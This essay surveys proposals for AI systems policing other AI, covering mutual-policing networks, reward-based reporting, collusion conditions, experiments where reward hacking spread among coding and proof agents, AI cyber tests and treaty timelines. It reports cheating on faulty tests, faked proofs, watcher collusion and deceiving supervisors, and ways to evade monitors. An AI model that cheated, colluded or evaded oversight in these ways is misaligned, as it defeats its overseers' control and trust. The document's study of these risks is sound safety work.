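Mutual policing works only if there are many AIs, all of them better off cooperating, with a peaceful way to settle disputes. Their final goals must differ, so that a mistake in one AI's goals doesn't decide everybody's future. They must also all find it worthwhile to stop any AI that improves itself without limit. Turchin and colleagues call the result a "Multipolar Singleton". The two words are compatible, since Bostrom says in *What is a Singleton?* that a singleton could contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

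Turchin and colleagues imagine superhuman AIs with great freedom to act. Each is limited only in self-improvement, and the other members of the group enforce that limit from outside.

The number of AIs affects how the network behaves. Two might settle into a cold war, a few dozen could act like nation-states, and thousands or billions, each not much cleverer than a person, might resemble human society. A slow takeoff makes larger numbers more likely because other projects have time to catch up.

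Large numbers protect less than one might expect, however. If one of 100 equally strong AIs starts doubling its strength while the others stay the same, it will outweigh the other 99 combined after seven doublings. In a network of 10,000 it needs fourteen, so a network a hundred times larger has only twice as long to respond. Seven doublings might be enough time if each takes a month, but not if each takes an hour.

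A rogue AI may not need to outweigh the network, because, as Turchin and colleagues concede, it could kill everybody through a local action such as building a huge nuclear bomb or a dangerous virus. They think many AIs could probably watch one another closely enough to prevent this or contain the damage. Real immune systems are less reliable. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year, and in autoimmune diseases the body attacks its own healthy tissue. A species can survive such failures because each one harms only a single member, but one failure of the AI network could kill everyone.

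Turchin and colleagues suggest that the network could grow out of AI teams that share their ideas, data and results. No team could then get far ahead, and any team that stopped sharing would attract attention. In 1939, for example, German scientists stopped publishing on uranium, which hinted that they were working on a bomb. But a team could take everyone else's results and share nothing important. Bostrom has also criticised openness for speeding up dangerous research.

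### AIs that report one another

Science fiction writer David Brin's WIRED article *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023) proposes a way to motivate AIs to police other AIs. He argues that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating. He thinks human societies have restrained powerful people best by making them compete, with lawyers opposing lawyers and companies opposing companies.

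Brin therefore proposes that AIs exist as separate individuals of roughly equal strength. Each would have a registered name and a "soul kernel", an identifying core stored in one piece of hardware. Customers and other AIs could check the kernel and refuse to do business with any AI that lacked one. An AI that exposed a rival's misconduct would earn a reward, such as more memory or processing power.

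This could adapt much faster than legislation, and it might keep working as AIs improve, because the watchers would improve too. But the reward undermines the equality the scheme depends on. If each successful report makes an AI 5% stronger, fifteen reports will make it about twice as strong as its rivals. The reward also gives AIs a reason to make false accusations or tempt others into misconduct. And refusing to do business with an AI has little effect if it is in a secret military laboratory and has no customers.

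Brin (2026) admits that he doesn't know whether his plan will work. He still favours mutual accountability because it makes societies more creative and wealthy, but accepts that it may be less stable than a hierarchy. That is a serious concession, because an AI police force may have to work without a single major failure.

### Security services without a single agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which people use Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each perform a particular kind of task. There would be no powerful individual AIs to police one another. One of the services would develop new services, so the collection could do almost anything, including improve AI technology.

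These AIs are limited in scope. A translation service might know more chemistry and psychology than any human translator, but it would use this knowledge only to translate. Nobody would need to build a general agent with plans of its own for this task.

Drexler thinks such services could protect the world even from superintelligent agents that don't share human values. The preparation would have four parts:

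1. AI teams compete in simulations, some designing attacks and others designing defences. The simulations favour the attackers' technology but give the defenders far more resources.
2. People deploy the best defences, with an ample safety margin, before dangerous agents exist.
3. Surveillance services estimate the most harm that each untrustworthy party could physically do.
4. Security services keep enough resources ready to stop it.

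People would choose the strategy at their own pace, while the services handled anything that needed a fast response. Drexler points out that an AI has what Bostrom calls a "superpower" only if its abilities in some field substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. A superintelligence that appeared in a well-prepared world would face defenders that were just as intelligent and much better equipped.

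The plan relies on the defenders having time to prepare unopposed. Drexler says that rapid progress with private tools could concentrate the strongest abilities in one leading group, which could then use them against everyone else. He also warns that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and that services might interact and together behave like an agent nobody intended. He leaves open who would control the surveillance, so his plan could bring the same danger of tyranny as AI police run by one state.

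### Would the watchers collude?

All these schemes fail if the AIs work together against people. A group of AIs might agree to overlook one another's violations, or even to deceive their human supervisors until they were strong enough to take over.

Drexler replies that collusion is not inevitable and that designers can make it very difficult. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists conditions that help or hinder collusion. The last column of the table applies them to a network of AIs that police one another.

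| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | A policing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | There are few | There are many | Many |
| Defectors | The plot can survive them | One can ruin it | Depends on whether anyone acts on a report |
| Similarity | The AIs share a history and goals | They have different histories and opposing goals | Perhaps many copies of a few models |
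| Communication | Any AI can contact any other | Designers restrict contact | Watchers have to share alerts |
| Decisions | They are repeated and visible | They are one-off and hard to observe | Repeated and visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Everyone shares it | Each AI knows only its own part | Largely shared |

The reply is convincing for oracles because an operator can give each one a single question, keep them apart and tell them nothing about the wider situation. It is less convincing for AI police, which have to patrol every day, recognise one another and exchange information. The transparency Turchin and colleagues want and the public identities Brin wants would also help the AIs coordinate a plot.

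Differences between the AIs therefore matter a great deal. Suppose a plot needs all 20 watchers to stay silent, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. The plot has a 12% chance of success (0.9^20) if they decide independently, but a 90% chance if they are copies of one model and all decide alike. If the plot needs only half of them to stay silent, even independent watchers will almost certainly fail to stop it.

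### How cheating spreads among AI agents

Recent experiments show that AIs can undermine one another's good behaviour without conspiring. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work properly.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Agents had instructions not to cheat and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. An agent could pass the test by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with labels showing whether the code had passed an automatic check.

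The table gives results from several of the experiments.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, with the same warning | 82% |

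The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. This suggests that catching an offender may not be enough for AI police if other AIs can study the offence. If a network circulated the details of an illegal method of self-improvement so that every member could look out for it, some members might learn to use it.

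Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds in networks where honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depends partly on the task.

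Warnings worked best when they came early and from more than one agent. In a team experiment with unlabelled work, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A single warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. This supports Brin's hope that AIs can restrain one another, as long as they give warnings before an official check approves the bad behaviour. An audit that reversed an earlier approval helped much less, cutting the cheating rate from 96% to 68%.

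Drexler's conditions only partly apply to these experiments, because the agents imitated one another and did not conspire. About 80% of them also ran on the same model, so they were much more alike than he recommends. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A mixed network might therefore contain the spread of cheating better, but Vaid didn't test one. It would also be hard to choose reliable members by their maker, since an earlier study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

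The experiments are weaker evidence about dedicated AI police. Most of the agents were there to write code, and nobody rewarded them for reporting others. Passing a faulty test is also a minor offence, and an agent that copies this behaviour might still refuse to help an AI take over the world.

In a Google DeepMind experiment, some agents did try to act as police, but they had no power to stop others from cheating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. According to the technology site tbreak, the group then "solved" its remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the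 agents objected by checking the fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes a real incident in which bad behaviour seems to have spread among OpenAI's agents through a message board. The paper finds no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the behaviour. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have attracted the worst agents instead of corrupting good ones. A police network would need honest agents where the cheating happens, with the power to remove bad entries or pause other agents, but a dishonest agent could abuse that power.

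### A stronger AI inside the network

Even a network of honest AIs may not stay balanced. According to an online summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book, a world with several superintelligences could go through a "second transition", a further technological leap that gives one of them a decisive strategic advantage. Turchin and colleagues use the phrase for the risk that a more powerful AI appears inside a system that includes people, such as Drexler's services, and no longer needs its human members.

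One AI could become dominant without a sudden takeoff. If one of 100 initially equal AIs grows 5% a month faster than the others, it will outweigh the rest combined after about eight years. With an advantage of 1% a month, it will take about 38 years. Neither case has an obvious moment to raise the alarm, and the other AIs may benefit from trading with the leader for most of that time.

Turchin and colleagues conclude that any such system needs AI police to prevent a second transition. But the police must be at least as capable as the AIs they watch, so the AI that outgrows the others may well be one of the police. The network could rotate police duties or cap every member's computing power, but it would then need a way to enforce the cap on its strongest members, which is the original problem.

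Another problem is that the human members are slow, and the pressure that turns oracles into agents would also favor leaving them out of more and more decisions. A balance between AIs protects people only if enough of the AIs have the goal of protecting them.

### Cheap and safe AI as a substitute

Mutual policing would be easier if fewer people wanted to build dangerous AI. Turchin and colleagues suggest selling "robotic brains", safe AIs with roughly human abilities that cannot improve themselves. They would be very cheap, as hardware or through the cloud, and able to do almost any job a customer wanted, so there would be little commercial reason to develop a riskier system. They could also provide a basis for worldwide AI policing, since they would already be everywhere.

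However, a brain that can do almost any job could probably also do AI research. Even if it couldn't improve itself, it might help its owner design something more dangerous. The limit would also have to hold in millions of copies, including those whose owners tried to remove it. Since the brains would be nearly identical, one flaw could affect them all.

The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark prefer what they call tool AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) uses the term for controllable systems that do not combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, a combination the essay would forbid. Tegmark's essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024) defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. This makes tool AI safe by definition but leaves open which systems qualify.

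Tegmark would let regulators decide which AI systems can be sold. He notes that makers of jet engines have to show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour, and he wants similar numerical guarantees for AI. Nobody can yet give such a guarantee for a general AI that matches or exceeds humans, so his rule would keep those systems off the market while allowing tools that met the standard.

Both argue that people would lose little by waiting. Keep The Future Human gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Developers could also use half their computation for general training and half for a narrow range of tasks, which might produce a system that is superhuman at those tasks and close to human level elsewhere. Aguirre accepts that cures for some diseases would come later and calls this a real loss,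 but he thinks it is much smaller than the risk of rushing.

He also admits that it is hard to keep a tool limited. Increasing any one of a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two, and a very general and intelligent system may be easy to turn into an agent.

### Whether buyers would accept a substitute

Aguirre says that major technology companies want to automate human work and capture a large part of the world's $100 trillion annual output. Tool AI is a poor substitute for that purpose because it still needs a person. Suppose a worker costs $100,000 a year and a tool triples the worker's output. Even if the tool is free, the same work still costs about $33,000 in wages. An agent that does the work alone for $10,000 is much cheaper, and the free tool would have to increase the worker's output tenfold to match it.

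The market in 2026 only partly supports the substitution argument. Many firms adopted cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so buyers will clearly accept a weaker system at a lower price. But spending on frontier systems and agents kept growing, and Vaid notes that the use of groups of agents rose sharply during the year. Cheap AI seems to have expanded the market without removing the demand for stronger AI.

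Cheap models are also not necessarily safe. Aguirre warns that users can remove most of the safety measures from an open model, and a general-purpose model can run as an agent whatever its price. Developers often make small models by training them on the output of larger ones (called distillation), and these models depend on somebody having built the expensive model first.

In Drexler's more careful version of the argument, a general agent adds little if specialised services can do nearly everything, so people have less reason to build one. But he also expects such services to make agents easier to build. Both the benefit of a dangerous project and the resources it requires would fall, and it is unclear which would fall faster.

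Aguirre would restrict dangerous systems rather than leave the choice to the market. He would cap the computation used to train and run AI, much as the MIRI treaty would cap training. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three dangerous properties, and offer makers of more limited systems protection from that liability. A good substitute would make these restrictions easier to obey and easier for voters to accept. Supporting the restrictions seems a more realistic role for tool AI than replacing them.

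### Buyers who want supremacy

Some buyers want an advantage over everyone else, which a product available to everyone cannot give them. A government that seeks military superiority will not get it from a cheap tool that its rivals also have. Likewise, a laboratory that wants to make a discovery first may take risks to gain a few months, even if a safer tool would eventually make the same discovery.

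Tegmark's essay replies to a strategy of this kind. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they cooperated. Tegmark calls the resulting competition a "suicide race" because nobody could control the winning AI, so both sides would lose. He therefore expects the United States and China to restrict their own developers out of self-interest, and later to jointly pressure other countries.

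This works only if governments share his view of the risks. One reader of the essay replied that much depends on whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. A government that fears a rival's victory more than its own AI may keep racing, no matter how good the available tools are.

Switching forty of fifty projects to harmless tools would help as much as putting those forty in perfect boxes, and all the remaining risk would come from the other ten. Projects that seek supremacy are likely to be among the ten, and they are probably more secretive and more willing to take risks.

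Tegmark is somewhat reassured that today's military AI is tool AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons. That preference may weaken in a crisis. If an enemy's system can plan and strike in seconds, a commander who insists on approving each decision may lose, and each side will have a reason to give its AI a little more freedom than the other's.

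## Can an AI be strong enough to stop dangerous AI and still be limited?

Policing AI with limited AI means trading some safety for strength, as a commander does when giving a weapon more freedom so that it can keep up with the enemy. The approach can work only if some level of ability is enough to stop dangerous AI and still safe to use, and if AI reaches that level before somebody builds a dangerous system.

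Call the lowest ability that is enough for the job R, and the highest ability that people can use without losing control M. A scheme can work only if

R ≤ M

If R is higher than M, every AI that could do the job is too dangerous to use.

The scheme also has to be ready in time. Suppose AI reaches R on date t_R, while governments or companies start setting up the scheme on date t_0 and need a period L to finish. If somebody switches on a dangerous AI on date t_D, the condition is

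max(t_R, t_0 + L) < t_D

In words, both the AI and the institution that uses it must be ready before the danger arrives.

People can change most of these quantities. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, from its safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. Better methods of control widen the safety range, which raises M. Developers can postpone t_D by holding back their capability frontiers, but only if all of them do so. People can lower R by taking over more of the work.

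| Job | What the AI must be able to do | What people supply | Is R below M? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting inspection data | Spot unusual sites, sales and power use | A treaty, inspectors and force | Almost certainly |
| Advising a government | Find a workable plan that experts missed | Questions, checks and the power to act | Unclear |
| Overpowering rivals | Defeat armed states before they can respond | Very little | Probably not |

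A program that sorts inspection data needs little general ability, and its mistakes usually send an inspector on a wasted trip. An AI adviser is useful only if its advice contains something that the people checking it don't already know. Overpowering rivals is the hardest job because R rises whenever the rivals improve. An AI able to defeat every government could also cause a global catastrophe if its operators lost control of it. A state that built one for police work would therefore have built a dangerous AI itself, so t_R could not come before t_D.

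### Yudkowsky's argument against weak AI

*AGI Ruin*, an essay on artificial general intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2022 and MIRI hosts in a later edited version, argues that no AI can meet the condition by being weak. Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for a deed that decisively prevents anyone else from building a lethal AI. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Powerful chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.
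2. A weak, harmless AI does not stop those five. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is harmless too.
3. The leader must therefore use its AI to stop the others while it is still ahead.
4. If ordinary abilities were enough for that, people could do it today without waiting for better AI. They cannot, because they face opponents about as strong as themselves.
5. The AI must therefore devise something that people could not have devised, and an AI that can do this is not harmless.

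Yudkowsky's example of the power needed to stop dangerous AI is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He doesn't recommend this and calls it a mild overestimate of the power needed. Such an AI would have to operate in a complicated world with technology that nobody has yet. It also couldn't learn by trial and error, since other people would notice long before the thousandth failed attempt. He also doesn't expect builders to confine an ability to its intended use, just as they couldn't build a program that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

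Muehlhauser and Salamon had objected to Goertzel's Nanny on similar grounds, but Yudkowsky's argument applies to any AI that does the job. He thinks that people could build a safe and powerful AI if they had a century and unlimited retries, but that in practice they will have neither.

The claim that people could already do anything a weak AI can do is the most doubtful step. Some jobs are beyond people only because there is too much work. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each of a million buildings in satellite images would need to work full-time for about 83 years. An image classifier could finish in days without any insight the analyst lacks.

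Yudkowsky could answer that a shortage of analysts isn't what keeps governments from stopping AI. Carlsmith similarly says that AI labour could help people negotiate, monitor and enforce a global pause, but that it's unclear how much this would achieve if the main obstacle is political will. This argument is convincing for schemes that force unwilling rivals to stop, but less so for treaties, because a government may refuse a deal it can't check and accept the same deal once checking is easy.

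Carlsmith also has reservations about the idea of pivotal acts. It often comes with the assumption that catastrophe is the default outcome, which he doesn't take for granted, and he thinks that looking for a single action can mislead people about what kind of improvement they need.

### Critch's reply

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had criticized the idea two months before Yudkowsky's essay appeared. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he argues that a laboratory does harm just by planning such an act, years before it can carry one out. Employees change jobs and talk, so other laboratories learn that this one is prepared to wreck their computers. Out of fear, they take more risks to develop the technology first. The laboratory also has to recruit people who are willing to break into other companies' property, and such people may not trust one another or wait patiently once they have the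 technology.

Critch accepts that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AI developers building them. A developer will probably have surprising abilities to demonstrate before it has a general AI, and it can show these to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the industry.

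Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) responds to *AGI Ruin*. He agrees that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act, and takes this as a reason not to look for a single actor. Many states and companies could each contribute part of the change, which he calls a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the emitters, and each country might install its own.

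Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vague. He asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Other readers objected that software for recognising rogue AI has to take in a lot of data and accept frequent updates, so a clever AI could probably hack it. They also said that if the suspicious computer is in China or Russia, an emitter based in the United States is hard to tell apart from a missile.

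Critch argues persuasively that the intention does harm, and Turchin's plan for one state to take over the world would do the same harm. But sharing the work still requires force against countries that refuse to take part. Sharing lowers R because nobody has to overpower the participants, but it lengthens L because every participant has to agree, pass laws and build something. One reader said that a plan with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. Another complained that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan.

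### AI with uneven abilities

R and M are single numbers only if ability is a single scale. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz instead treats each ability as a separate dimension. An AI is dangerous because of a combination of abilities, so one that is very good at chemistry could still be safe if it were very bad at persuasion and hacking. Mateusz calls the region where an AI is useful enough and still safe the "Goldilocks Zone".

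An AI assistant in a drug laboratory, for example, would need to read the literature and design experiments. It shouldn't understand human psychology well, or know enough about computers to copy itself elsewhere. A person or a simple program would check every experiment before it began. Since nobody can be certain that an AI is inside the zone, its operators should also be able to notice trouble early and interrupt the AI.

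The post also discusses a deliberately odd proposal to train a scientific AI only on texts translated into Sumerian. A weaker AI would translate the scientific AI's answers into English only if they were about medicine. If the scientific AI escaped, it would struggle to persuade anyone, and any Sumerian text online outside the study of ancient texts would be a clue to where it had gone.

Mateusz's best evidence is AlphaFold, which is extremely useful to biologists and cannot cause a catastrophe by itself. Some of the other evidence is now weaker. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play perfect tic-tac-toe, which suggested that an AI can be strong in some areas and weak in others without anyone planning it. General models have improved so much since then that developers can hardly count on such gaps. They would have to create them on purpose, by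 leaving subjects out of the training data or removing abilities after training.

Whether they could do this for AI police depends on the task. Mateusz calls a field high-risk if the abilities that bring the benefits are hard to separate from those that do the damage. By this definition, looking for cooling equipment in satellite photographs is not high-risk, but reading a rival's secret code probably is, because an inspector that can recognise an efficient new training method also understands it well enough to use it. This is Yudkowsky's point about red and blue cars, and it seems right here. Mateusz leaves open whether the zone exists.

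### What general models can already do

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the clearest evidence so far about R for one kind of enforcement, breaking into a rival's computers. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed every time. A model had first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April. According to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP news agency report published by Geo News, the speed of progress surprised AISI.

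AISI planted no way into the network because it wanted to find out whether models could discover one themselves, according to its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Both models did original security research along the way, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks.

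The test was easier than a real attack. The network was small, with no real users and no person or AI defending it. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reached a more cautious result, finding that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI also calls its network hardened, so the two evaluators evidently apply different standards for hardening.

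OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, for instance, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In its preliminary evaluation of Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached this level. A state that wanted to sabotage a rival's training run would need much the same ability, so AI may be close to R for this job.

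M is harder to measure, but the recent evidence is discouraging. In the summer's incidents, models attacked real organisations during tests that were supposed to be harmless. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others think training should stop. If the pessimists are right, the strongest systems are already above M, and a state that used one for sabotage would be relying on a system that its developers could not control.

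### When the police and the policed use the same models

The systems that now look most useful for police work have broad abilities. Zorz, for example, describes both Astra models as general-purpose language models. A government could still confine and monitor such a model, but these external limits fail if the model escapes. AlphaFold is limited by its own narrow abilities, so it would stay limited even if it escaped.

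General ability also helps the people being watched. A secret project could use a strong model to look for flaws in the inspectors' monitoring software, or to make a forbidden training run look like ordinary use. Each attempt would cost a few hundred dollars, which is too little to stop such a project.

The police have advantages too. Inspectors can enter a building, demand its records and choose the day of their visit. They can keep their own computers off every network, and they can run the same model as the cheats, but on more chips. We can infer little from AISI's test about how a network would fare if defenders like these were also using AI.

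If laboratories keep their best models to themselves, a regulator with access only to released models would be inspecting companies that have much stronger ones. A law could require each company to lend inspectors its strongest model, but the inspectors would then depend on a tool made by the company under inspection, which would have a motive to build in a blind spot. Borrowing a rival company's model would be somewhat safer, unless both companies had an interest in hiding the same thing.

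### How soon dangerous AI might arrive

AI is doing a growing share of AI research, which could bring t_D forward. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, draws on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4%.

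All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and dismiss all its human ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. A company that had passed both milestones could probably build a dangerous AI soon afterwards, though neither milestone is the same as t_D.

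The median forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher depend on the method. They range from February 2027, in a version of the group's own model adjusted to fit METR's figures, to mid-2028, in an extrapolation of how much AI staff say AI helps them. The forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. A forecast that moved by a year or more in one autumn could move back, so for planning it is safer to treat t_D as unknown than to replace one confident date with another.

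### How long institutions take

Past arms treaties give some idea of L. Ireland proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958. The resulting Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on July 1, 1968, and entered into force on March 5, 1970, nearly 25 years after the first atomic bombs. A working group in Geneva began preparing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1980. The convention opened for signature on January 13, 1993, and entered into force on April 29, 1997.

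The table shows when an AI treaty would be in force if it started in January 2027 and took as long.

| Precedent | Time needed | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, from signature | 20 months | September 2028 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, from signature | 51 months | April 2031 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, from first proposal | 11 years | 2038 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, from first working group | 17 years | 2044 |

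If dangerous AI arrives at the end of 2027, all of these are too late, including the two that assume governments already have a finished text to sign. If it arrives at the end of 2030, only the fastest is in time. Inspectors also still have to find things after a treaty enters into force, and the United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons only in 2023.

Classifiers that can sort inspection data have existed for years, so t_R has passed, and for this task the scheme is held up by t_0 + L rather than by the AI. Even the MIRI draft allows two years to bring the smallest clusters under monitoring.

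Governments have occasionally been much quicker. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks, and it entered into force that October. They had already been discussing test bans for five years, and they left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The treaty covered explosions that each side could detect from outside. An AI agreement could likewise start with the data centres that satellites can find and leave the harder inspections for later.

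Lifland and colleagues would rather postpone t_D, first through an industry-wide pause and then through an international agreement. A pause needs far less preparation than a treaty, because a few companies could begin one in a week. But until inspectors arrive, each company must take the others' word that they have stopped, and a competitor that secretly continued would gain the most. The pause could probably last the months that governments need to sign a simple agreement, but it is unlikely to last the years they took to agree on chemical weapons.

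### If AI is a normal technology

All this assumes that dangerous AI may arrive fairly soon. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it without a technical breakthrough. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay by oliviahelens, they advise governments to try to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They also warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence will make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal.

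On this view, t_D is far away or never comes, and an AI Nanny or a global AI police force would create a risk of tyranny without any benefit. Restricting AI to a few approved organisations would also concentrate power, and a society that relied on those few would suffer more if one of them failed.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that gradual effects don't show that a technology is normal, because they may speed up later. The essay also warns against slowing down defensive AI while adversaries speed up their attacks. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, but for reasons that have more to do with AI being abnormal.

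A stronger reply is that AI research faces few of the obstacles that slow AI elsewhere. A hospital has to train its staff, satisfy regulators and worry about lawsuits before it can rely on a new system, while an AI company can use its latest model to help build the next one the same day. METR's estimate suggests that this is already speeding up research. Narayanan and Kapoor could still answer that faster research doesn't give an AI control over anything, and that people decide what powers it gets. The containment failures of 2026 make that answer less reassuring, although the models did little damage.

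The objection is much more serious for some schemes than others. Suppose that AI police run by one state would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe but bring a 5% chance of permanent tyranny, and that both outcomes are equally bad. The police would do more good than harm only if the original risk were above 10%. If treaty inspections also halved the risk but brought only a 0.5% chance of tyranny, they would do more good than harm at any risk above 1%. These figures are only illustrative, but someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 2% could consistently support the inspections and oppose the police. Better network security and public reports of AI accidents would be worth paying for even if the risk were close to zero, because ordinary criminals and software faults already do enough harm to justify them.
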